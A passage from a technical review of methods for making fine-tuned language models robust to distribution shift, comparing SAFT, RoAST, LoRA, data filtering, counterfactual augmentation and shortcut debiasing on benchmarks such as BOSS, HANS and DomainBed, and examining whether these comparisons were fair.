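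This choice accounts for only part of the gain. With the best share for each task, SAFT beats plain fine-tuning by an average of 1.8 points. With one share for all five tasks, the average gain is 1.6 points at 0.025%, 1.4 at 0.05% and 1.0 at 0.1%, the share the paper recommends as a default. The same ten of the fifteen OOD sets improve at all three shares.

The choice matters more for T5-3B, a larger model that the paper tests on three tasks. The best shares give gains of 1.9 points on sentiment, 1.4 on toxicity and 1.7 on question answering. At 0.1%, sentiment keeps its full gain, but toxicity falls 0.3 points below plain fine-tuning and question answering 1.2 below. (The toxicity figures use a plain average of 66.3, recalculated from the three test scores, because the 67.18 printed in the paper does not match them.)

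The averages for T5-large and DeBERTa-large also combine two different patterns. On sentiment, entity recognition and question answering, SAFT at its best share raised scores on eight of the nine OOD sets, and the average gain across all nine was 1.9 points. On toxicity and inference, it raised scores only on AdvCivil, by 8.9 points, and ContractNLI, by 18.7, while scores on the other four sets fell by an average of 4.3. FreeLB's average gain also came mostly from AdvCivil and ContractNLI.

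SAFT's score of 57.4 on ContractNLI may be a real improvement, since a model could apparently get only 46.3 by giving every contract the same label. But on ANLI its score fell from 37.2 to 30.3, which is worse than guessing at random among three labels. A developer would prefer this model only if they expected to use it on text much like contracts.

The AdvCivil gain is less convincing. Before fine-tuning, T5-large scored 79.5 on AdvCivil and 14.9 on Civil Comments, most likely because it labeled nearly every comment toxic. A model that stays close to the pretrained model may keep some of that tendency, which raises its AdvCivil score regardless of how well it distinguishes toxic comments from civil ones.

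Feature distortion also doesn't fully explain SAFT's gains. T5 generates its answer as text using its pretrained output layer, so four of the five tasks involve no random head. Entity recognition does need a new head, but SAFT and LoRA both started from one that had already been trained, so some of their gain there may come from training the head first.

### Combining selective updates with adversarial training: RoAST

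Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *ROAST*, combined selective updates with a form of adversarial training similar to FreeLB. They reasoned that adversarial training raises the loss and so causes large updates, which can overwrite useful pretrained knowledge. RoAST works as follows:

1. Add a small disturbance to a text's embeddings, in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Train on the original and the disturbed copy, with a penalty when the model's predictions for the two differ.
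3. Rank each weight's importance by the sum of its squared gradients, and scale the ranks so that s runs from 0 for the least important weight to 1 for the most important.
4. Update each weight with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−2β(s − α))), where α sets the cut-off and β its sharpness.

With α = 0.6 and β = 5, a weight with rank 0.9 has a 95% chance of an update, and one with rank 0.3 has a 5% chance. (Kim and colleagues print the exponent without its first minus sign, but that formula would favour the least important weights, which contradicts their description.) The ranking changes after each pass through the data, while SAFT keeps the same selection of weights throughout.

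RoAST's headline gains over plain fine-tuning, 18.39% on sentiment and 7.63% on inference, are averages across five measures, not gains in OOD accuracy. For each measure, Kim and colleagues calculate how much of the possible improvement RoAST achieved. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 91%, for instance, is 10% of the possible improvement. The table shows the five measures separately, with percentages recalculated from the published scores for RoBERTa-large.

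| Measure | Sentiment, plain → RoAST | Share of possible improvement | Inference, plain → RoAST | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 96.29 → 96.87 | 15.6% | 89.97 → 90.64 | 6.7% |
| Accuracy on shifted datasets | 91.79 → 92.38 | 7.2% | 64.31 → 63.95 | −1.0% |
| Accuracy on adversarial text | 66.30 → 72.57 | 18.6% | 48.60 → 51.33 | 5.3% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 7.11 → 5.45 | 23.3% | 12.64 → 11.02 | 12.8% |
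| Detection of unrelated inputs | 86.72 → 90.37 | 27.5% | 92.09 → 93.25 | 14.7% |

On ordinary shifted datasets, RoAST gained 0.59 points on sentiment and lost 0.36 on inference. Only the sentiment gain exceeds the variation between the three seeds. These shifts are also milder than those in BOSS, at least on sentiment, where plain fine-tuning already scored almost 92%, leaving little room for improvement.

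The gains on adversarial text are larger, at 6.3 and 2.7 points, but the test somewhat favours RoAST. Kim and colleagues made some of the examples by attacking plainly fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models. These examples exploit the weaknesses of plain fine-tuning, so a model trained differently may do better on them without being harder to attack.

Their comparison also covers several other ways of staying close to the pretrained model. Weight consolidation penalizes the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights. Child-tuning trains a chosen subset of the weights, much as SAFT does. The scores below are averages over five shifted datasets for sentiment and seven for inference, with standard deviations across seeds.

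| Method | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.79 ± 0.13 | 64.31 ± 0.58 |
| Linear probing then fine-tuning | 91.85 ± 0.17 | 64.70 ± 0.54 |
| Weight consolidation | 92.15 ± 0.25 | 65.04 ± 0.55 |
| Child-tuning | 91.75 ± 0.23 | 64.09 ± 0.84 |
| FreeLB | 91.94 ± 0.38 | 64.94 ± 0.14 |
| RoAST | 92.38 ± 0.12 | 63.95 ± 0.51 |

Weight consolidation, the most direct way to stay close to the pretrained model, has the best record across the two tasks, but its gains are only 0.4 and 0.7 points. Selecting weights by importance seems to matter little for these shifts. When Kim and colleagues assigned RoAST's ranks at random, the method scored 92.25 on sentiment and 64.13 on inference, almost the same as the full version. The importance ranking helped more with the other measures, particularly the detection of unrelated inputs.

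Another approach smooths the network's response to its input without restricting which weights can change. In *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, Jukić (2025) penalises large first and second derivatives in the network's layers, so that a small change in the input has a small and steady effect on the features. Jukić reports improvements on both in-distribution data and unseen domains. Like FreeLB, the method mainly controls behaviour close to each training text.

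### Low-rank adaptation and weight averaging

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains only two much smaller matrices, adding their product to W. If W has 1,024 rows and columns, it contains about 1.05 million weights. At rank 8, the two smaller matrices measure 1,024 × 8 and 8 × 1,024 and together contain 16,384 weights. Developers use LoRA mostly to save memory, and any gain in robustness is a side benefit.

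On BOSS with T5-large and DeBERTa-large, LoRA at rank 8 beat plain fine-tuning by an average of 0.7 points on OOD data. At rank 1 it was 0.7 points worse on average, with losses of 3.7 points on toxicity and 2.8 on inference, so training fewer weights does not always improve OOD performance. The choice of weights also matters. At its smallest share of trained weights, SAFT trained fewer weights in T5-large than rank-1 LoRA did, yet gained 1.6 points on average.

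Theory gives some reason to expect LoRA to behave like full fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato show that, in a linear model trained for one pass, the amount the features change under the two methods differs approximately by a constant factor. If so, LoRA's robustness should depend a good deal on its learning rate, as it did in a more recent experiment on in-distribution data.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained 400-million-parameter models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, mostly with 15 seeds per method. With learning rates taken from earlier work, the fully fine-tuned encoder beat LoRA on OOD data, scoring 69.6% to 63.8% on synthetic adversarial prompts and 82.4% to 79.1% on real chat messages. However, LoRA's learning rate was too high. After the researchers tuned both methods the same way, ID accuracy was almost equal, at 84.4%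 for LoRA and 84.1% for full fine-tuning. The OOD scores come from models trained before this tuning, so they do not show which method is more robust when both are well tuned.

LoRA may also move further from the pretrained model than its small size suggests. Alderete and colleagues cite a study of six RoBERTa-base tasks in which LoRA added directions to the weights that were nearly at right angles to the pretrained ones and caused forgetting. Wang, Gu and Huang (2026) avoid adding such directions in *VeFA* by only rescaling the inputs to each frozen layer, and they report less forgetting than with LoRA on language and image tasks. But they define robustness as keeping the pretrained model's accuracy on other datasets, and a model can forget one task without getting worse at another on new text.

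Weight averaging sets each weight between its pretrained and fine-tuned values. If a weight is 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after, an equal average uses 0.25. The method fits the argument for preserving pretrained features, but *SAFT* compares against it only on images. Training the head first helps much less on text than on images, which suggests that image results are a poor guide to text.

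### What remains of the claim that nothing beats plain fine-tuning

The claim is too strong as a general statement about BOSS. SAFT at its smallest share had a higher OOD average than plain fine-tuning on each of the five tasks, which none of the five methods in the original comparison achieved. But plain fine-tuning in that experiment scored about 33 points lower on OOD data than on ID data, and SAFT recovered about a twentieth of that difference. SAFT also usually lost some ID accuracy.

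The figures for SAFT and RoAST come from the teams that proposed them. Training the head first has more independent support on text, since three other teams have found gains from it, but the gains are small where figures are available. The closest outside evidence on SAFT's central idea comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that Child-tuning did no better than plain fine-tuning.

SAFT is therefore worth testing for sentiment and question answering, with the share of weights fixed in advance or chosen on separate validation data. The case for using it on natural language inference is much weaker, because its higher average there depends entirely on its results on contracts. A developer who already uses LoRA to save memory has no clear reason to return to full fine-tuning for robustness, as long as the rank is not too low and the learning rate is well tuned.

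## Does a gain on one shift carry over to another?

The gains on BOSS may be small and uneven because the methods are weak and do little about any shift, or because they are narrow and each helps with one kind of shift but does nothing, or some harm, on others. A weak method is of little use to a developer, but a narrow one is useful if the developer knows what kind of text to expect. Several teams have tested the same method on different shifts, mostly in natural language inference.

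### Filtering helped inference and hurt question answering

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, compared plain fine-tuning on one dataset with four alternatives: adding other datasets, adding edited copies of the training examples, debiasing the model and filtering the data. For natural language inference, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, made the copies with EDA and debiased with the learned-weight ensemble of Clark and colleagues. For question answering, they fine-tuned BERT on Natural Questions, used a different debiasing method and added five more datasets.

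The filtering method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on small subsets of the data and removes the examples that are easy for them. Like focal loss, it relies on the idea that easy examples are more likely to contain a shortcut. Gokhale and colleagues removed 90% of SNLI this way. For question answering, they trained ten models, each on nine tenths of the data, and used each model to predict the answers in the remaining tenth from the passage without the question. They kept the 10% of examples with the worst predictions.

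The table gives accuracy for inference and exact match for question answering. The inference averages were calculated for this report from the published scores, with HANS kept separate from the other seven OOD scores.

| Training | SNLI (ID) | Seven other inference scores | HANS | Natural Questions (ID) | Six OOD question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.6 | 68.4 | 46.1 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
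| More datasets | 87.8 | 68.7 | 50.8 | 65.1 | 42.7 |
| Edited copies | 87.2 | 68.5 | 50.7 | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 68.6 | 51.2 | 64.6 | 34.3 |
| Filtering | 62.6 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 49.6 | 21.4 |

Filtering looks like the best method for inference only because of HANS, which accounts for its entire average OOD gain of 4.0 points over all ten scores. HANS also accounts for nearly all of the gain from the other three methods. The HANS gain may also overstate how much filtering helps. Plain fine-tuning scored only 21.7% on one part of HANS, which is hard to explain if the score covers both of that part's labels, since they are equally common. If it covers only the pairs without entailment, a model can raise its score simply by predicting entailment less often.

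On question answering, filtering lowered the score on all six OOD sets, by 11.5 points on average. Adding datasets raised the score on all six, by 6.8 to 11.9 points. Filtering also lowered average accuracy on text altered by small automatic edits, from 79.7% to 64.3% for natural language inference.

Some of the damage must come from training on a tenth of the data. Gokhale and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits by comparing filtered training sets with random ones of the same size. The random sets gave better OOD accuracy, so at least in that experiment, the filter removed examples that were more useful than average.

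The effect of filtering can also depend on the pretrained model. In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) trained models on increasing numbers of "hard" MultiNLI examples, those for which a model's confidence in the correct label had stayed low during an earlier training run. With about 25% of the training data, RoBERTa-large did well on both MultiNLI and HANS. With another 13% of the data, it lost its accuracy on HANS. They found no such point for BERT-base.

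### Edits that flip the label

To create counterfactually augmented data, people change a text as little as possible so that its correct label flips, whereas EDA makes random edits and keeps the label. For example, a premise describing a lady standing next to two children who are eating a pizza entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis produces a contradiction. Every other word now appears once with each label, so only the verb predicts the label in this pair. In principle, this removes even shortcuts that nobody has identified.

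Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowdworkers make such edits. According to *PairCFR* (2024), which trains on the resulting data, the inference set contains 2,266 original SNLI pairs and four edited versions of each, or 9,064 edited pairs. The data also include 2,440 film reviews with one edited version each.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether the edits were better training data than ordinary examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on a mix of 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. On MultiNLI, training on the augmented set worked better than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. If an edit takes a crowdworker about as long as a new example, as an earlier study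 had found, this result gives no reason to pay for edits instead of new examples.

They also tested the models on MultiNLI pairs with "and false is not true" added to every hypothesis. The phrase contains a negation but does not change the correct answer. On these pairs, the augmented model did worse than both others, including the one trained on a fifth as many examples. Editing also reduces variety. The augmented set contains 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

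Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a more specific explanation. An edit that flips the label by changing "eating" to "drinking" teaches a model to look at verbs. It also teaches the model that "two" is irrelevant, because "two" appears under both labels, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have flipped the label. A model trained on ordinary data might have learned to check the number.

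They make the argument precise with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1, and each feature has an average of yμ in the training data. Reliable features keep this relation at test time, but the shortcut does not. A complete edit of a positive example moves its reliable features from about μ to about −μ and leaves the shortcut unchanged. The shortcut then has the same value under both labels, so its correlation with the label is zero and least squares gives it no weight. Least squares also gives no weight to any reliable feature that the editor left unchanged.

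Incomplete edits can therefore be worse than none. Suppose the noise in each feature has variance 1, and ‖μ‖² is 1 for the reliable features together and 1 for the shortcut. If error is the mean squared difference from a model that uses all the reliable features and ignores the shortcut, it is 0.17 without augmentation. It falls to 0.03 if the edited features account for nine tenths of the reliable ‖μ‖², but rises to 0.30 if they account for a quarter.

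Joshi and He then looked for the same effect in real data. They sorted the edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs plus 700 edits of a single type. The baseline was fine-tuned on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Bold marks scores above the baseline.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Numbers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
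| Word swaps | **79.7** | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | **79.3** | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | **69.8** |
| Phrase swaps | **77.1** | **76.4** | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | **70.2** |

Training on word swaps improved results on word swaps but worsened them on everything else. Training on insertions lowered the negation score by 14 points. Gains from training on phrase swaps carried over better, probably because replacing a phrase can change almost any part of the meaning.

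The explanation also implies that more varied edits should help even if the number of examples stays the same. Joshi and He found that accuracy on MultiNLI rose when they added edit types without adding examples. Beyond about 2,000 examples, however, ordinary pairs gave higher accuracy than edited ones. The advantage also disappeared with a stronger pretrained model. On MultiNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% without it, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with it and 73.8% without it.

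The edits also strengthened some old shortcuts. For example, negation became an even better clue to contradiction. On MultiNLI pairs where the hypothesis contains a negation word but doesn't contradict the premise, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

The results for question answering are more encouraging. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, including 683 word-swap edits in a training set of 9,427 raised accuracy by 1.7 to 11.8 points on all five types of edit tested. But training on edits that added or removed a negation slightly lowered accuracy on word swaps and phrase swaps. When Joshi and He tested on questions from another dataset, adding more edited data made the results worse.

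### Training against word overlap

Word overlap in inference is probably the most studied shortcut in language data, and HANS is the usual test for it. Some methods look weak even on this test. Bhargava and colleagues tried HEX, which removes from a model's representation whatever a simple word-based model has learned. With BERT-base, it scored 50.6% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, and 56.3% on MultiNLI. Adapters, which are small trainable layers inside a frozen network, scored 75.9% on HANS with RoBERTa-large, against 80.0% for plain fine-tuning.

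The bias product of Clark and colleagues helps on HANS. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested whether the resulting model is also better on other test sets in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*. They trained BERT-base on MultiNLI, using the bias product against three shortcuts, one at a time: word overlap, clues in the hypothesis alone, and sentence length. Each score is the median of three runs.

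| Test set | Plain | Against overlap | Against hypothesis clues | Against length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| Pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 72.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Pairs that go against surface patterns | 73.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| Pairs with misleading words in both sentences | 65.4 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 66.9 |
| Antonyms and related word meanings | 85.6 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
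| Premise and hypothesis exchanged | 82.6 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Irrelevant text added to the premise | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 82.7 |
| Four general inference sets, average | 58.0 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| MultiNLI (ID) | 83.5 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 80.9 |

Training against word overlap raised the HANS score by 7.2 points but lowered scores on five of the other six challenge sets, by up to 3.8 points. The average on four general datasets also fell. Most of these losses are small enough to be noise individually, but there is no sign that the gain on HANS made the model better at inference in general. The correction for sentence length lowered the HANS score by 4.3 points.

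Corrections do not always combine well. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues multiplied all three bias-only models into one product, the HANS score fell to 61.5%, below plain fine-tuning. Training three models, each with its own correction, and combining their predictions gave 72.5% on HANS and small gains or ties on most other sets. But they compared this ensemble with a single plain model, and combining several models often improves scores however they were trained.

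A correction also assumes that the shortcut comes from the task's training data. *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) reports an apparent exception in SWAG, where a model must choose the most plausible of four continuations of a scene. A model that uses only word overlap gets 26% on SWAG, about the same as guessing (25%), so overlap is not a useful clue there. Yet models fine-tuned on SWAG did worse than guessing when a wrong continuation shared most of its words with the scene. Downweighting biased examples can't help in this case, because the training set apparently has none.

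The same method can also have very different effects on different tasks. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), training alongside a weak model improved results on HANS by 24%. For question answering, the gain on SQuAD passages with a distracting sentence was 1%, or 3% with a modified loss. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) similarly reports smaller gains on stress tests for overlap and negation than on HANS. One reason it gives is that the stress tests add distracting phrases, which may confuse a model in other ways.

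Testing only on HANS can also hide an improvement on other datasets. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (2022) proposes a method that makes predictions for separate spans of the text. HANS was the only dataset where the method did worse than its baseline, at 50.6% against 53.2%.

Some gains do carry over. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), which introduced HANS, adding HANS-like examples to the training data improved results on HANS and on a separate dataset that also depends on sentence structure. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports gains of up to 13.3% on HANS from generated training data, and significant gains on MultiNLI pairs whose labels cannot be guessed from the hypothesis alone. Both interventions changed the training examples, and new examples can show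 the model what to use instead of the shortcut. The bias product only changes how much the model learns from each example.

HANS is also becoming less useful as a test. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports 98.5% on the lexical overlap part of HANS for a DeBERTa-v3-base model trained on MultiNLI. A method that fixes BERT-base's weakness on that part may have little left to fix in a newer model.

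### When another shortcut takes over

A model that stops using one shortcut might learn the task properly, or it might switch to a different shortcut. It is hard to tell which with real data, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts. So Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six small tasks, each with exactly two shortcuts. They trained BERT not to rely on the first and treated the second as unknown.

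In one task, the model has to recognise synonyms. For example, "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" instead. For the known shortcut, Ravichander and colleagues replaced "hate" with "like" in some pairs with entailment and with "love" in some pairs without it. The hidden shortcut is that the first sentence entails the second if both begin with the same prefix, such as "What we think", and does not if the prefixes differ.

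All three debiasing methods largely stopped the models from using the known shortcut. The next table shows how often the models' predictions agreed with the hidden shortcut. A model that doesn't use the hidden shortcut should score about 0.5.

| Task | Plain | Reweighting | Bias product | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers of two lists | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
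| Compare sums | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Check whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Recognise synonyms | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Resolve "and" and "or" | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Resolve pronouns with common sense | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

Reweighting and the bias product increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. Reliance became almost total on divisibility and pronouns, the two tasks that BERT could not learn. Accuracy on those tasks without shortcuts was about 50% before and after debiasing, so the hidden shortcut was the only useful signal left to learn. Reliance rose only slightly on comparing two numbers, which BERT had learned well. But reweighting raised reliance sharply, from 0.637 to 0.904, on "and" and "or", where plain BERT scored 100% without shortcuts.

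Confidence regularisation was a partial exception. This method makes the model less certain on biased examples without discounting them. It reduced reliance on the hidden shortcut in three tasks, but it lowered accuracy without shortcuts from 94.5% to 85.5% when the task was to compare two numbers.

These tasks are artificial, and real shortcuts are usually more numerous and less clear-cut. Still, the experiment offers a mechanism for the pattern in Liu, Zheng and colleagues' results. Giving less weight to examples that can be solved using overlap makes overlap less useful, so the model learns the next easiest feature instead. A test for overlap will show an improvement whether that feature is a word's meaning or another quirk of the dataset.

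### Do OOD scores rise and fall together?

If robustness were a single ability, a model that became more robust should improve on many OOD sets at once. Liu, Zheng and colleagues computed correlations between challenge sets across ten models, but such correlations are hard to interpret because stronger models tend to score higher on everything. Two test sets can appear related only because scores on both depend on general competence.

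Boglioni and colleagues removed that common factor. While fine-tuning a model, they repeatedly measured its ID accuracy and its accuracy on several OOD sets. For each OOD set d they fitted a curve fᵈ that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, and computed the residual at each checkpoint t:

eₜᵈ = (OOD accuracy on d at t) − fᵈ(ID accuracy at t)

A positive residual means that the model did better on d than its ID accuracy would suggest. The partial correlation between two sets is the ordinary correlation between their residuals:

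ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(eᵈ¹, eᵈ²)

The following invented scores show why this matters.

| Checkpoint | ID accuracy | HANS, actual | HANS, predicted | Residual | PAWS, actual | PAWS, predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 48 | 50 | −2 |
| 2 | 70 | 53 | 55 | −2 | 57 | 54 | +3 |
| 3 | 80 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| 4 | 90 | 67 | 65 | +2 | 61 | 62 | −1 |

The model's scores on HANS and PAWS both rose during training, and the correlation between them was 0.76. The correlation between their residuals, the differences between actual and expected scores, was −0.80. Whenever the model did better than expected on HANS, it did no better than expected on PAWS, and usually did worse.

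Boglioni and colleagues applied the method to four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo2, from 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 128 examples from either MultiNLI or SNLI, with three runs per setting. They then tested it on seven OOD sets: whichever of those two it wasn't trained on, WNLI, SciTail, RTE, HANS, ANLI and PAWS. They dropped all neutral pairs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

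Partial correlations between test sets followed no stable pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become consistently stronger with model size, and changing the training set did not reveal a clearer pattern.

A single test can be misleading about which model is more robust. After training on SNLI, the largest OLMo2 model scored 69.6% on PAWS, compared with 49.7% for the largest OPT model. On SciTail, OPT scored higher, with 76.8% against 60.7%. The two were closer on MultiNLI, where OPT scored 86.0% and OLMo2 84.1%.

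The study tested no robustness methods, so it is limited evidence about them. It followed ordinary fine-tuning runs on very little data. Many of the scores were close to 50%, including nearly all of OPT's on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS. Residuals around such scores are mostly noise, which makes correlations unstable even if the underlying abilities are related. The results are good evidence that one OOD score can't substitute for the rest, but weaker evidence that the different kinds of robustness are separate.

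### One assumption per method

Most of these results fit a simple explanation. Like the five methods in BOSS, filtering and counterfactual editing each depend on an assumption about what stays the same between training and use. Filtering depends on the assumption that easy examples are the misleading ones, and counterfactual editing on the assumption that the words people changed are the ones that matter. A method shows a gain on a test set built around its assumption, but a varied suite contains many shifts that violate it. FreeLB's large gain on AdvCivil may come from such a match between method and test set.

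A suite's average can hide the fact that a method works well on one particular shift. If a method gains 6 points on one of fifteen test sets and loses half a point on each of the others, its average change is −0.07 points. The method would look useless, but it might be the right choice for a developer who faces that one shift.

The explanation doesn't cover every result, because some methods are weak even on the shift they target. HEX failed the test it was meant to pass, and the bias product against hypothesis clues slightly lowered both scores on the sets built to expose those clues. Reweighting can also lose its effect on any shift once a model fits its training data closely.

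This explanation is also too easy to apply after the fact, because whatever the mix of gains and losses, one can usually find a reason why the method suited the test sets where it gained. In a fair test, researchers would predict which test sets each method should help on, then run it with many seeds. If the gains fell on the predicted sets no more often than on the others, or disappeared on new test sets with the same kind of shift, the methods would be weak and the apparent matches would be luck.

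The explanation would also be wrong if a single method, with the same settings throughout, beat plain fine-tuning on new domains, examples where shortcuts fail, and attacked text, across several tasks and backbones. Consistently positive partial correlations between OOD sets, in models that score well above chance, would also suggest a general kind of robustness that one method could improve. Adding datasets has come closest so far. It improved results on all six question-answering sets, but in the inference experiment it gained only 0.2 points outside HANS.

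## Were the comparisons fair?

The comparison on BOSS by Yuan and colleagues has some problems that put the robustness methods at a disadvantage and others that favour them. Together, these problems could easily hide a gain of a point or two, but they are less likely to hide a large one. A much more careful comparison on images did not find a large gain either.

### Giving every method the same tuning

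Most robustness methods have settings that plain fine-tuning lacks, such as FreeLB's ε and focal loss's γ. A researcher who tries fifty settings for a new method and one for the baseline will probably report a gain even if the method does nothing. DomainBed, the image testbed built by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, prevents this by putting every algorithm through the same steps:

1. Hold out one domain for testing and train on the others.
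2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings for the algorithm and train a model with each.
3. Pick one of the 20 models using a fixed rule.
4. Do the same with every other domain as the test domain, and average the results.
5. Repeat the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits.

Many researchers repeat only the final training run, with different seeds. Step 5 also repeats the search for settings, so it shows how much of a method's lead came from luck in that search.

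Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for step 3. The first picks the model that does best on held-out examples from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn, trains a model on the rest, tests it on the omitted domain, and picks the settings with the best average. The third, which they call an oracle, picks the model that does best on held-out examples from the test domain. They do not consider the oracle a valid way to run a benchmark, because a developer facing new data has no such examples. The table gives average accuracy over seven image datasets for plain training (ERM) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), along with the largest gain over ERM by any of the eight other algorithms.

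| Rule for choosing settings | ERM | IRM | Largest gain over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | +0.2 |
| A training domain left out | 63.8 | 62.9 | +0.9 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | +0.5 |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than a point under any tuning rule. But tuning IRM on the test domain and ERM on the training domains would make IRM appear 2.2 points better. When both are tuned by the same rule, IRM scores between 1.0 point below and 0.3 points above ERM.

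Earlier papers reported that their algorithms beat ERM, but they used weaker versions of ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM runs beat the best published result by 0.8 to 2.0 points on all four datasets where they made the comparison. They credit a larger network, stronger data augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. This comparison with published results was also uneven, because the older algorithms had not had the same advantages. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that some might beat ERM if they did.

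*PGrad* (2023), which proposes a new training method, describes its experiments as following DomainBed's protocol but draws two combinations of settings for each test domain instead of 20. Two draws may easily miss the settings that suit an algorithm, so the result depends more on how well the range of settings was chosen.

The robustness methods in BOSS may have had too little tuning. Yuan and colleagues name the methods and backbones when they describe the comparison, but they do not explain there how they chose each method's settings. If they took the settings from earlier papers, plain fine-tuning had an advantage, because its few settings are well understood, while a good ε for BERT may be poor for T5. Poor settings might also explain why the bias ensemble lost so much more accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs than Clark and colleagues' own version did.

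### Why test data make a poor guide to settings

Choosing settings on OOD test data can raise a method's score both by finding settings that suit the new data and by picking out a lucky run. SAFT's main results, for example, came from picking the best of three settings by OOD score. If equally good settings have scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of three will, by luck alone, score 0.85 points above their true accuracy on average, and the best of 20 will score 1.87 points above it. Plain fine-tuning doesn't get this advantage if the researcher runs it only once.

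Choosing settings on in-distribution data can be unfair to robustness methods. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that validation examples from the training domains contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so a model that relies on that correlation scores better on them than one that has stopped relying on it.

This seems to have happened to IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label differently in the training and test domains. IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when settings were chosen on the training domains, but 70.2% and 58.5% when they were chosen on the test domain. IRM could evidently learn something that ERM did not, but the usual validation data could not be used to find the settings it needed. IRM's 0.3-point lead in the last row of the table comes entirely from this dataset. On the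 other six, it averaged 1.8 points less than ERM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. A reasonable compromise is to choose the settings on a shifted dataset that is not one of the test sets, as Koh and colleagues did in WILDS. A researcher using BOSS could set aside one of the candidate datasets that Yuan and colleagues rejected, such as SNLI for natural language inference. Researchers should try the same number of combinations of settings for every method, including plain fine-tuning.

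### How much scores vary between runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average.

The same 100 models varied far more on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts based on shared words and sentence structure. The table covers the half of HANS where these shortcuts give the wrong answer.

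| Shortcut | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| The hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| The hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase of the premise | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

In one kind of example, the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, so "The doctor visited the lawyer" becomes "The lawyer visited the doctor." The second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these examples ranged from 0% to 66% across models. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, so the starting weights and the order of the training examples determine which one a model reaches.

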